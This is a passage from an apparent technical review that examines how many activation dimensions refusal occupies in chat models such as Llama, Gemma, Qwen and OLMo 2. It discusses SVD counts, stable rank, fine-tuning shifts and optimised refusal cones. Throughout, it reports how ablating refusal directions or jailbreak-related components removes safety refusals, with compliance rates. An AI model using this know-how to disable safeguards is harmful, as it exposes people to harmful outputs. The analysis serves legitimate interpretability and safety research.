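Centring can change the result as much as the choice of rows. If the n rows aᵢ have the average m, then

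Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ = n·mmᵀ + Σ (aᵢ − m)(aᵢ − m)ᵀ

The left side determines the singular values before centring, and the last sum determines them afterwards. Centring therefore removes the term n·mmᵀ, which lies along a single direction. For paired differences and for Labunets's matrix, m is the difference in means, d. Centring these rows removes the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues before the dimensions are counted.

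In Labunets's matrix, a centred row is

(hᵢ − μ_B) − (μ_H − μ_B) = hᵢ − μ_H

where hᵢ is the activation for harmful prompt i. The harmless prompts have dropped out. The centred count describes only how the harmful prompts differ from each other, and it would be the same with any other set of harmless prompts.

In the three-coordinate example, centring turns the squared singular values 72, 24 and 12 into 72, 12 and 0. The value that becomes 0 belongs to (1, 1, 0), the only direction that controls refusal in that model. In a real model, some variation along d usually remains, because harmful prompts differ in how far their activations extend along it.

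Without centring, a long d can hide everything else. Let D be the squared length of d, and T_H the total variance of the harmful activations. The squared entries of Labunets's matrix add up to n(D + T_H), and the rows' squared dot products with the direction of d add up to at least nD. It follows that

stable rank ≤ 1 + T_H/D

If d is long compared with the spread of the harmful prompts, the stable rank is close to 1, no matter how many directions the spread occupies.

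Centring the five domain vectors removes 60% of the total and leaves the values 1.15, 0.37, 0.29 and 0.20. The rank falls from five to four, but the number of components needed to reach 80% of the variance rises from two to three. The first component now has 57% of the variance and the first three have 90%. The experimenters reported the same percentages, which suggests that they centred their vectors. They interpreted the first component as a core refusal direction with domain-specific directions around it. But after centring, the first component is the contrast between weapons and cybercrime on one side and the other three domains on the other. Centring had already removed the part that all five domains share, because that part was in the average.

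In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) measured the effect on larger matrices. Each row was a chat model's activation on a harmful prompt minus the activation on the same prompt of its base model, the version before instruction tuning. With 200 prompts and τ = 0.95, the average count across layers was 12 in Llama-3.1 8B, 17 in Gemma-2 9B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B. After centring, it rose to between 76 and 80 in all three. The uncentred counts were 2.0 to 3.9 times as high when only the chat model received its chat template as when both models did.

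The average row in Nakamura's matrix differs from d because it includes everything that tuning changed for harmful and harmless prompts alike. The first singular direction had cosines of 0.18 to 0.39 with the difference in means. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts from every row raised the cosines to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma.

Treating the average and the variation around it separately avoids the choice between centring and not centring. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* keeps one refusal direction, subtracts the mean difference from each pair, removes what is left along the refusal direction, and then takes three more directions from the remainder. The resulting subspace has four dimensions, but the researchers fixed that number before their later experiments, so it isn't an estimate of how many dimensions refusal occupies.

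### Variance is not control

The main objection to all these counts is that they measure how much activations vary, not how that variation affects refusal. Harmful prompts differ in topic, length and style, and a language model has to represent those differences whether or not it refuses. A component can therefore explain much of the variance and have no effect on refusal, like h₃ in the three-coordinate model. Conversely, a direction with little variance can determine whether the model refuses.

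Contrasts unrelated to refusal also give low counts. Nakamura repeated the measurement on Llama and Gemma, comparing English with French and questions with statements. These contrasts needed only about two to three times as many components as the harmful prompts, still less than about 1% of the available dimensions.

Defenders of the method can reply that SVD only finds candidate directions, which an intervention can then test. Nakamura tested them by ablating the first k singular directions in a band of middle layers and counting refusals on 100 new harmful prompts. The table gives refusal rates as percentages. Without ablation, they were 97% for Llama and 96% for Qwen.

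| Directions ablated | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 8B, random directions | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 97 | 92 |
| 3 | 80 | 94 | 54 |
| 5 | 92 | 93 | 24 |
| 10 | 66 | 96 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 87 | 1 |
| 50 | 3 | 95 | 1 |

The number of components needed to explain most of the variance does not predict how many directions an experimenter has to ablate to stop refusals. In Gemma, the matrix needed 17 components for 95% of its variance, but ablating the first direction alone nearly eliminated refusals. Llama needed only 12 components on average, but still refused two thirds of the prompts with ten directions ablated. The order of the singular values was also a poor guide to each direction's effect in Llama. Ablating only the second direction left 99% refusals, while ablating any one of the next three left 94%.

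The random directions are a weak control because a few random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions contain almost none of an activation. Removing high-variance directions might damage the model for reasons unrelated to refusal. Nakamura detected refusals by matching 15 keywords, which cannot distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense. It used a judge model only to check Llama's replies with zero, three or five directions removed. A stronger control would ablate directions with just as much variance on harmless text and check that the replies still make sense.

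### Sample size and shuffled labels

A matrix with n rows has a rank of at most n, or n − 1 after centring, so a small number of prompts can make a high-dimensional cloud look flat. For the participation ratio of centred data, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of recorded neurons. It assumes that all three quantities on the right are large. Researchers can record every coordinate of a language model's activation, so only the number of prompts matters here. If the true ratio is 50, then 60 prompts give an estimate of about 27, and 200 prompts give 40. Chun and colleagues also provide a corrected estimator, which leaves out the products of an input with itself that cause most of the bias.

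Nakamura checked the uncentred counts at one middle layer with 50, 100 and 200 prompts. They were 9, 16 and 17 in Llama and 12, 22 and 24 in Gemma, so they seem to level off. But at a late layer of Qwen, the count was 49 with all 200 prompts and averaged 36 in bootstrap samples, which contain only about 63% of the distinct prompts. That count might well keep rising with more data, and so might the centred counts of 76 to 80, which the sample-size check didn't cover.

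Small samples have the opposite effect when each row is an average over a few prompts, because noise makes estimates of the same direction differ. The five-domain experiment used 20 prompts per group. If the total variance is 16 times the squared length of d, as in the earlier example, the formula from the previous section gives a cosine of 0.56 between two independent estimates of one direction. Five such estimates would have one eigenvalue of 3.22 and four of 0.44. The stable rank would be 1.6, the participation ratio 2.2 and the two entropy ranks 3.1 and 4.5, with three components needed for 80%. These numbers are almost the same as those for the real vectors, even though all five estimates are of a single direction. Noise of this kind would not explain why the real cosines are above 0.6 within the two clusters of domains and below 0.4 between them, a pattern the counts don't capture.

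Shuffling the domain labels can test whether the five domains really have different directions. One would pool the 100 harmful prompts, split them at random into five groups of 20, do the same with the harmless prompts, and recompute the eigenvalues. Repeating this many times gives the range of second eigenvalues that noise alone would produce. If the real value of 1.12 lies well above that range, the domains differ by more than sampling error. The difference could still reflect topic rather than refusal, so the additional direction would also have to pass an intervention test.

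For Labunets's matrix, one would shuffle the harmful and harmless labels instead. Components that are just as large with shuffled labels reflect general variation between prompts, so there is no reason to attribute them to refusal.

With paired differences, this test fails if the experimenter swaps labels only within pairs and does not centre the rows. A swap turns a row a into −a, but (−a)(−a)ᵀ equals aaᵀ, so the singular values do not change. In the three-coordinate example, replacing (1, 3, 6) with (−1, −3, −6) again gives 72, 24 and 12, while the average difference changes from (2, 2, 0) to (4/3, 0, −4). An uncentred count of paired differences therefore does not depend on which member of each pair was the refusal. The average difference does, so the experimenter should use the shuffled labels to test its length instead.

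## What ranks have been measured, and does refusal training set them?

Models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, so researchers can also count the dimensions of the change that training makes. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after extra safety training and found that a few directions account for most of the change. Labunets measured stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in OLMo 2 1B and proposed that they are low because refusals in training data tend to open with the same words, which pushes the activations for different harmful prompts in the same direction.

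### The change that safety training makes

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already refuses plainly harmful requests. Pan and colleagues trained it to also refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or otherwise try to get around safety training. Using 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts, they trained one version with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given output, and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. The average harmfulness score of replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

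For each prompt and layer, the team recorded the activation at the position of the first generated token, both before training (x) and after it (y). They then fitted the matrix W and the vector b that predict y from x with the smallest average squared error:

y ≈ Wx + b,  so  y − x ≈ (W − I)x + b

The singular value decomposition of W − I splits the shift into separate terms:

(W − I)x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

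Each term moves the activation along uₖ by an amount that depends on how far the original activation extends along vₖ. Pan and colleagues study the vₖ, which they call components, and call v₁ the dominant component.

Pan and colleagues define effective rank as the number of components needed to reach a share τ of the sum of the σₖ², which is the count K from the previous section. After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first 10 of the model's 32 layers, regardless of τ. It peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the final layer. After DPO, it was still rising at the final layer, which they tentatively attribute to more varied outputs.

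These ranks leave out any shift that all prompts share. If training added the same vector to every activation, the fit would give W = I and put the whole vector into b, so the measured rank would be zero.

The singular values also don't reflect how much the activations vary along each component. The k-th term contributes σₖ² times the variance of vₖ · x to the variance of the shift. Suppose σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 1, so σ₁² is 90% of the sum of squares and the effective rank at τ = 0.8 is 1. If the activations have a variance of 1 along v₁ and 9 along v₂, each term contributes a variance of 9, and the shift varies equally in two directions.

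The fit is not unique either. Each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so the fitted matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, and 2,600 prompts are too few to determine it. Many matrices fit the data equally well, and the rank depends on which one the fitting procedure returns.

W − I describes what the extra training changed, not how the finished model refuses. Pan and colleagues point out that it may not include features the model already had. Some of the counted directions could also be by-products of training. Pan and colleagues offer a proof that every direction in the shift helps the training objective once training has converged, but it shows only that removing a useless direction would leave the objective unchanged, which is compatible with convergence.

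### What the components respond to

Pan and colleagues tested whether the dominant component is related to refusal by using it as the weight vector of a classifier that predicts whether the model will refuse. In later layers, both this component and the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues predicted refusal accurately. In early layers the refusal direction was more accurate, though the best of the first 100 components came closer to its accuracy than the dominant component did. The components had cosines near zero with the refusal direction, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction combines several safety directions. This is possible, but it would take a great many components, because a vector made up equally of 100 orthogonal components would still have a cosine of 0.1 with each. The refusal direction could also lie mostly outside the components' span.

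The team then looked for the words that activate each component. They projected a layer's activations onto the component and traced the squared length of the projection back through the network to assign each prompt token a share of that squared length. They used a similar calculation to estimate how much components at layer 14 contribute to the dominant component at layer 25. The words in the table come from an example prompt the team wrote.

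| Component at layer 14 | Words with the largest shares | Contribution to the dominant component at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dominant) | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| 2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5 | "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| 6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The dominant component responds to the harmful subject, while the smaller ones respond to how a jailbreak is written. Component 6, for example, matches PAIR, a jailbreak method that often sets up an imaginary scenario and tells the model to begin its reply cheerfully.

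Interventions support this interpretation. Removing component 6 at layer 14 during generation made the model stop refusing PAIR prompts, but it still refused other jailbreaks. Removing the dominant component at layer 25 eliminated refusal altogether. Neither removal did much damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity (lower is better) was 7.10 before safety training and 6.59 after it, then rose to 7.32 with component 6 removed and 7.04 with the dominant component removed.

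The smaller components seem to influence refusal of particular kinds of prompt, while one direction late in the network controls refusal as a whole. Such a model has several refusal-related dimensions geometrically, but one may be enough to control whether it refuses.

A broader intervention is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller components together, sparing those that correlated strongly with harmfulness, and refusals fell. But the activations of harmful prompts moved along the dominant component in the opposite direction from those of harmless prompts, so the fall cannot be explained by harmful prompts coming to resemble harmless ones. The intervention may instead have pushed the activations outside their normal range.

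It is also unclear how far the supervised results apply to refusal. The main text describes the training targets for harmful prompts as refusals, but according to the appendix, the model learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe. If the appendix is right, the dominant component may control that classification rather than the decision to decline a request in conversation. The team also trained Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, but the ranks come only from Llama 3.1 8B.

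### Low stable ranks in OLMo 2

Labunets measured a finished chat model instead of a shift, using the uncentred matrix from the previous section (harmful activations minus the harmless average). In seven sets of 60 prompts, the stable rank was around 1 to 3, both at layer 7 and at layer 15, the last one. (Labunets counts the model's 16 layers from zero.)

The stable rank of 60 prompts' activations could be as high as 60, so the small sample does not explain the low values. The difference in means, d, partly explains them, because the bound in the previous section implies that even a stable rank of 3 requires the total variance of the harmful activations to be at least twice the squared length of d. Labunets also cites work showing that transformer activations can have low stable ranks in general, so a low value may have nothing to do with refusal.

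### Counting the openings of refusals

Labunets's explanation begins with the first token of each refusal in the training data. Take N refusals and write a matrix E with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. Two different columns have a dot product of 0, because no refusal has two first tokens. The dot product of column k with itself is cₖ, the number of refusals that open with token k. The squared singular values of E are therefore the counts cₖ, which add up to N, and

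stable rank of E = N / (largest cₖ) = 1 / (share of the most common first token)

If all 80 refusals in a dataset open with the same token, the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If four tokens open 20 refusals each, it is 80/20 = 4. But if one token opens 56 refusals and three others open 8 each, it is 80/56, or about 1.4, even though there are still four openings.

Real chat models are close to the first case. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that, on harmful prompts, Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". If "I" is a single token, it is the first token of at least 96.1% of Llama-2's replies, so the stable rank is at most 1.04.

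Other models' refusals have more varied openings. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) lists the most frequent openings in safe replies to 2,000 harmful prompts. All ten of Llama 3.1's begin with "I can't", while Mistral's include both "It's important to note that" and "I'm an AI and I". If Labunets is right, models trained on refusals as varied as Mistral's should have higher stable ranks. However, these openings come from the models' replies, and those in their training data may be more varied.

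### From openings to activations

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to give the tokens of the target reply a higher probability. At the final layer, each token k has a vector wₖ, and its score is essentially the dot product of wₖ with the activation h. The model converts these scores into probabilities pₖ. If the target reply opens with token r, the loss on that token is −log pᵣ, and it falls fastest when h moves along

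wᵣ − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the average of the token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal opens with "I", every harmful prompt contributes the same wᵣ, and the gradients point in similar directions unless the predictions differ a lot between prompts.

More openings raise the rank of these gradients, but by less than the lemma gives for E. Suppose the token vectors are orthogonal unit vectors and the untrained model always predicts "Sure". The training directions are then wᵣ − w_Sure. With m equally common openings, their stable rank works out to

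2 / (1 + 1/m)

This gives a stable rank of 1 for one opening, 1.6 for four and 1.9 for sixteen. The stable rank never exceeds 2 because all the directions share the term −w_Sure. In OLMo 2, the stable rank of the final layer's gradients also soon levelled off as Labunets added openings.

The formula may also explain why Pan and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 at the final layer after supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the model chooses only between the labels "safe" and "unsafe", with probability p for "safe". The training direction is then (1 − p)(w_safe − w_unsafe) for a harmless prompt and −p(w_safe − w_unsafe) for a harmful one, and both lie on the same line. With DPO, the targets were full replies, so nothing restricted the shift to one line. The return to rank 1 may therefore result from having two labels, in which case it is weak evidence about refusal.

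Gradients pass back through the network to reach the middle layers. Labunets proves that if the same matrix carried the gradients of all prompts from one layer to another, it could raise or lower their stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest singular value. This bound is weak over many layers. Even with κ = 2 at each of the eight steps from layer 15 to layer 7, the factor could be as large as 4⁸ = 65,536. When Labunets paired 80 fixed prompts with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different openings, the stable rank at layer 7 was 1.9 to 2.5 times that at layer 15. At both layers, the stable rank rose with the number of openings, which must have caused the increase because the prompts stayed the same. However, this experiment measured gradients and did not train the model.

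### Do the gradients match the refusal direction?

Training changes activations by changing the model's weights, so the activations may not move along the gradients above. For each prompt, Labunets therefore took one very small training step using only the first token of the reply, recorded how the prompt's activation changed, and restored the weights. These changes form a matrix that can be compared with the matrix of harmful activations.

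At layer 7, steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction on average. Steps towards a compliant reply or random English words moved them the opposite way. The two matrices also had similar stable ranks for refusals at layers 7 and 15.

The directions matched less well. At layer 15, in all seven prompt sets, the principal components of the refusal changes overlapped with those of the harmful activations more than the components for compliant or random replies did. At layer 7, where ablation is effective, the overlap was lower and depended more on the prompt set than on the type of reply. Without centring, the leading direction of the changes at layer 7 had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. A cosine of 0.56 means that about 31% of the leading direction's squared length lies along the refusal direction.

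Labunets took these steps in a model that had already learned to refuse. Early in training, its predictions and weights were different, so the steps may not resemble those that originally produced the refusal direction. Labunets also used only the first token of the reply, and later tokens could contribute other directions.

Comparing published versions of OLMo 2 shows roughly when the direction appears. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model refused little, and ablating the difference in means had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and ablation removed some of the refusals. Ablation removed considerably more after DPO and the later reinforcement learning, but the refusal direction and the stable ranks changed little during those later stages, so stable rank cannot be the only thing that determines how well ablation works. The derivation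 doesn't cover DPO or reinforcement learning, which use different objectives.

### Varying the openings

Labunets first tested whether a higher stable rank makes ablation less effective by varying the prompts and leaving the model unchanged. The test used nine subsets of 80 prompts, all of which the model refused. Prompts were grouped by the first token of the refusal, and each subset drew on 1 to 16 groups. With more groups, the stable rank of the harmful activations rose, ablation produced smaller increases in harmful replies, and its effect on the refusal rate fell slightly.

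The prompts themselves could also explain this association. Each subset contained different prompts, and prompts that call for differently worded refusals may also differ more in topic or style. That alone would spread out their activations and raise the stable rank. The dataset's refusals were also much more varied than those the model wrote.

Fine-tuning makes it possible to vary the refusals while keeping the prompts fixed. Labunets paired the same 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, distributed as evenly as possible. The formula N/(largest cₖ) gives stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3 for the first-token matrix E. Twelve openings give a stable rank of only 10 because 40 refusals do not divide evenly among them, so some openings occur four times. Labunets trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and used the first checkpoint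 that refused at least 60% of the questions.

Copies trained with more openings had higher stable ranks, especially in the middle and later layers, and lost fewer refusals when Labunets ablated the difference in means. This comparison needs matched refusal rates, because a model that rarely refuses can lose only a few refusals.

This is the best evidence that refusal training affects the rank, since Labunets chose the openings and kept the questions the same. But it comes from only five conditions in one small model, which had already learned to refuse harmful requests before the experiment. The copies also needed different amounts of training to reach 60%, which matters because the effect of ablation changed during training. Over the whole run, the largest drop in refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings (22 of 40 questions) and 37.5 points with 16 (15 of 40). If we treat the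 questions as independent samples, the difference of 17.5 points has a standard error of about 11 points.

The experiment also didn't test whether varied openings protect a model against a more thorough attack. Labunets ablated only one direction at a time, estimated from the same prompts used to test it. If varied openings spread refusal over three directions, for example, removing all three might still disable it. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) removed one, three and five directions from Qwen3 models of different sizes. Removing one was enough in the smaller models, but removing several led to more compliance in those with 8 billion parameters or more.

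### Other differences in training

The kind of training can also change where the refusal direction points. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained each of three base models in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a preference method called ORPO, and training on replies that reason about the request before deciding whether to refuse. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning. Replies that begin with reasoning do not open with a refusal, so the result fits the idea that first tokens matter. But the replies also differed in content, and ORPO used a different number of prompts.

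*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary Llama-2 7B Chat with two versions that had received adversarial training. This training adds disturbances designed to make the model fail, either to the vectors that represent the input tokens or to the activations at a later layer. The team computed the difference within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and decomposed these differences with SVD. They then ablated each model's difference in means and counted the remaining refusals on 520 harmful prompts. The stable rank in the table is 1 divided by the first component's share.

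| Model | Share of first component | Share of second component | Stable rank | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 49% | 5% | 2.0 | 20% |
| Disturbed input vectors | 44% | 5% | 2.3 | 38% |
| Disturbed activations | 54% | 20% | 1.9 | 17% |

Ablating a single direction left the most refusals in the model with the highest stable rank, as Labunets's hypothesis predicts, although the comparison did not deliberately vary how refusals began. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence, and the confidence intervals for 20% and 17% overlap. The model trained with disturbed activations is the only one with a large second component, yet it kept the fewest refusals after ablating just one direction.

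## What do directions found by gradient descent show?

The methods described so far derive directions from activations and then test whether those directions affect refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues instead search directly for directions that affect refusal. They start with a random direction, ablate and add it while the model runs, and adjust it until both interventions work. This search can find directions that comparing averages would not, and they used it to find cones of up to five dimensions.

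### The objective

The model's weights stay fixed during the search, and only the direction r changes. Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that gets lower as r works better. It calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each coordinate of r, then moves r a little way downhill. The loss here is a weighted sum of three terms:

1. Ablating r should end refusal. The model reads a harmful prompt with r removed at every layer, and the term is −log p, where p is the probability it then gives to a prepared answer.
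2. Adding r should induce refusal. The model reads a harmless prompt with a multiple of r added at one layer, and the term is −log p for a prepared refusal.
3. Ablating r should leave harmless answers unchanged. The term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the ablation, which is zero if they are identical.

The model itself wrote the prepared texts. The team ablated the difference in means to get answers to harmful prompts, and added it to get refusals of harmless ones. So although r starts out random, it is trained on texts that the difference in means helped to produce.

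In Llama-3 8B, ablating directions trained both to end and to induce refusal gave compliance rates above 80%, compared with about 20% for a direction trained only to induce refusal. Training without the addition term also made the direction less effective. The third term limits side effects. In Qwen2.5 3B, giving it more weight reduced the damage to general benchmarks. Compliance fell only slightly up to a certain weight, then dropped sharply.

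### One optimised direction

Wollschläger and colleagues compared the optimised direction with the difference in means in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, using harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Averaged over the models, the compliance rate was 72.1% after ablating the difference in means and 71.9% after ablating the optimised direction. When they instead subtracted a fixed multiple of each direction, the averages were 65.9% for the difference in means and 69.9% for the optimised direction. The clearest gain was in side effects, as ablating the optimised direction lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 3.1 points on average, compared with 5.6 points for the difference in means.

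For ablation, a search over all directions found nothing much stronger than the difference in means. In Llama-3 8B, the compliance rate was 80.3% with the optimised direction and 79.7% with the difference in means. Piras and colleagues measured far lower rates with the same two methods, but the rate with gradient descent was about twice the rate with the difference in means. The two teams used different test prompts and extracted their directions from different data, so the advantage of optimisation seems to depend on the setup.

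### From a direction to a cone

The algorithm looks for a cone by training N orthogonal unit vectors b₁, …, b_N together, again from a random start. The directions in the cone are the mixtures r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N with no negative λ, scaled to length 1.

In each training step, the algorithm samples mixtures uniformly from the cone and computes the three-part loss for them and for the basis vectors. It then adjusts the basis vectors to reduce the loss and makes them perpendicular again by subtracting from each vector its overlap with the earlier ones. The loss is computed separately for the basis vectors because they lie at the edges of the cone, where directions tend to fail first.

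Training may not produce a cone in which every direction works. The team searched the last 20 training steps for a basis whose vectors all worked. If there was none, they took the basis whose sampled directions were most effective when ablated. They then drew 256 directions from the cone and measured the compliance rate after ablating each. This gives a distribution of 256 rates for each cone, and the cone dimension depends on how many weak directions one accepts.

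Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the dimension grows, the directions in a cone vary more in effectiveness, and the least effective become much weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions become considerably less effective at five dimensions, so the researchers treat four as the limit for that model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, effectiveness declines more slowly in larger models.

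They suggest that larger models have room for more orthogonal refusal directions because their activations have more coordinates. The number of coordinates alone is unlikely to be the constraint, since even Qwen2.5 1.5B has 1,536, far more than five orthogonal directions need. The smallest model also started lower, with a compliance rate of 53.5% after ablating one optimised direction, compared with 75.7% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

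In the Qwen2.5 models, nearly all sampled directions induced refusal when added, even those from high-dimensional cones where many directions worked poorly for ablation.

An informal experiment on another behaviour shows that many orthogonal directions can pass a test that only involves adding them. The experimenter took a vector that made a small Qwen chat model reply in computer code, and used gradient descent to find orthogonal vectors that reproduced its effect on a later layer. Several hundred of them made the model write code when added, although they had to be almost three times as long as the original. The model seems unlikely to have hundreds of separate mechanisms that make it write code.

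*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, fitted cones to stored activations instead of intervening on the model. It measured the margin between harmful and harmless prompts along each direction. By the third dimension, the smallest margin among the sampled directions was near zero in all three models. The method may cause part of this decline, because it starts from the difference in means. If the margin is the gap between the two groups' averages, it is zero along any direction orthogonal to their difference in means. Some margin can remain because the difference in means can vary between languages. Even so, a low dimension count based on this margin doesn't contradict a five-dimensional cone found by intervention.

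### Could a single score produce the cone?

In the three-coordinate example from the first section, refusal depended on a single score, yet every direction in a three-dimensional cone induced it. The following calculation extends that example to N directions. It concerns an idealised model, not a result from a real one. Suppose the model refuses whenever one linear score, w · x, exceeds a threshold, where w is a unit vector. Choose N orthogonal directions that each have a cosine of 1/√N with w. The squares of these cosines add up to 1, so w lies in the middle of the cone:

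w = (b₁ + … + b_N) / √N

A sampled direction r has the cosine c = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)/√N with w. This is smallest at the basis vectors, where it is 1/√N, and reaches 1 in the middle. Adding αr changes the score to

w · (x + αr) = w · x + αc

Since c is always positive, every direction in the cone raises the score. With N = 5, a basis vector needs to be about 2.2 times as long as w to have the same effect.

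For ablation, write a harmful activation as x = x₀ + aw, where aw is the part that causes refusal and x₀ is the rest. Removing r changes the score to

w · x′ = w · x − c(r · x) = w · x − c²a − c(r · x₀)

If x₀ has no component along r, the last term is zero and ablation removes a fraction c² of the refusal part. For a basis vector, c² is 1/N. The table compares the two interventions. Its last column shows the average of c² over directions sampled uniformly from the cone, which is (1 + (N − 1) · 2/π)/N.

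| N | Effect of adding a basis vector, relative to w | Share removed by ablating a basis vector | Average share removed by ablating a sampled direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 33% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 20% | 71% |

Ablation is the stronger test because the share it removes falls as 1/N at the edges, while the effect of addition falls only as 1/√N. This may explain why the direction trained only to induce refusal worked so poorly for ablation. A modest cosine with w is enough to induce refusal, and once refusal is nearly certain, moving r closer to w barely lowers the loss. Joad and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Directions from different refusal categories acted alike when added, but ablation left several components of refusal in place.

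The last column matters for interpreting the published cones because most sampled directions lie well inside the cone, where they overlap heavily with w. In five dimensions, only about five of 256 samples (2%) have a cosine above 0.95 with a basis vector. A high median compliance rate is therefore weak evidence against a single score, and the lowest rates are more informative. These rates fall as the dimension increases, directions at the edges fail early, and addition gives better results, all of which we would expect from a single score.

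A five-dimensional cone in which ablating any one basis vector ends refusal would be harder to explain with a single score. If ablating a basis vector removes only 20% of the refusal part, the model stops refusing only if the harmful prompt exceeded the threshold by less than that amount. This would have to hold for most harmful prompts and for each of the five basis vectors. Wollschläger and colleagues do not show that their cones are like this, since ablating the weakest directions in the larger cones often fails to end refusal.

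### Where the argument can fail

The share c² depends on assumptions that a real model may violate. The calculation assumes that a single linear score at one layer determines whether the model refuses, whereas the experiments ablate at every layer and token position. Removing a small part of the refusal signal in early layers could stop later layers from building up the rest, which would make ablation more effective than c² suggests. The calculation also assumes that everything in x₀ is unrelated to refusal and that harmful and harmless activations share no fixed offset along r.

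*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) explains why that last assumption is doubtful. Typical activations can be offset far from zero, so zero is not a neutral value for the component along a direction. Ablation sets the component along r to zero, which removes this offset as well as the part that causes refusal.

An offset, meaning a component shared by harmful and harmless activations, can make a single-score model pass the ablation test. In an example with N = 4, a refusal part of a = 4, a harmless score of 0 and a threshold of 2, a basis vector has c = 0.5. Without an offset, ablating that vector lowers the harmful score from 4 to 3, and the model still refuses. With an offset of 6 along the vector, ablation lowers the score by a further 0.5 × 6 = 3, to 0, and the model answers. With an offset of −6, ablation would raise the score from 4 to 6.

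To correct for the offset, Marshall and colleagues replace the component along r with its average on harmless prompts instead of zero:

x′ = x − (r · x)r + (r · μ_B)r

In the example, this removes exactly c²a = 1 in all three cases, and the model still refuses. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, ordinary ablation produced nonsense, while corrected ablation produced coherent text. Repeating the cone measurements with this correction would show how many directions pass because they remove the refusal part and how many because they remove an offset. The third term of the training objective doesn't rule out offsets, because the score of a harmless prompt already below the threshold can fall further without changing the answer.

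### Do different directions do different things?

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for signs that the directions complement each other. For every prompt, they sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and kept the one whose ablation worked best. For comparison, they ablated a single optimised direction, generated the same number of replies with random variation, and again kept the best. The cone did better with only a few samples, but with more samples the random variation mattered most. The gain from the cone grew with its dimension and stopped growing at four.

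Directions can complement each other in this way even when refusal depends on one score. In the three-coordinate model, ablating (1, 0, 0) lowered the scores of the three harmful requests from 4 to 1, 3 and 2. If the threshold is 2.5, the model then answers the first and third. Ablating (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 3, 1 and 2, so the model answers the second and third. Choosing the better direction for each request makes the model answer all three, even though refusal depends only on h₁ + h₂.

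Orthogonal directions can affect each other in later layers, because each layer transforms its input non-linearly. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means and found that ablating either one made activations in later layers align less with the other. They then added a penalty for such changes and trained a series of "representationally independent" directions, which barely influenced each other or the difference in means. Each was less effective than the difference in means, and later ones tended to be weaker, but all worked better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the compliance rate rose with each additional independent direction they ablated, and with four or more, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means. Ablating differences in means from several layers brought no improvement.

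These independent directions are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are. If the model's only refusal score were the dot product with the difference in means, ablating a direction that leaves this dot product unchanged could not end refusal, so refusal must depend at least partly on something else. That could still be a single score along another vector. If orthogonal directions each removed part of that score, ablating them together would also be more effective than ablating one. The independence test measures changes in cosine, so two directions can pass it and still influence the same later computation.

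*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that several methods for steering refusal worked through largely the same circuits. Their vectors shared many of the most important coordinates but differed in the rest. Setting up to about 40% of a vector's coordinates to zero at random preserved most of its effect. Two directions can therefore look quite different and still work through the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues likewise found several distinct directions with comparable control over safety refusal, though they count safety refusal as one-dimensional because a single direction is enough to control it.

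### Does the model use these directions?

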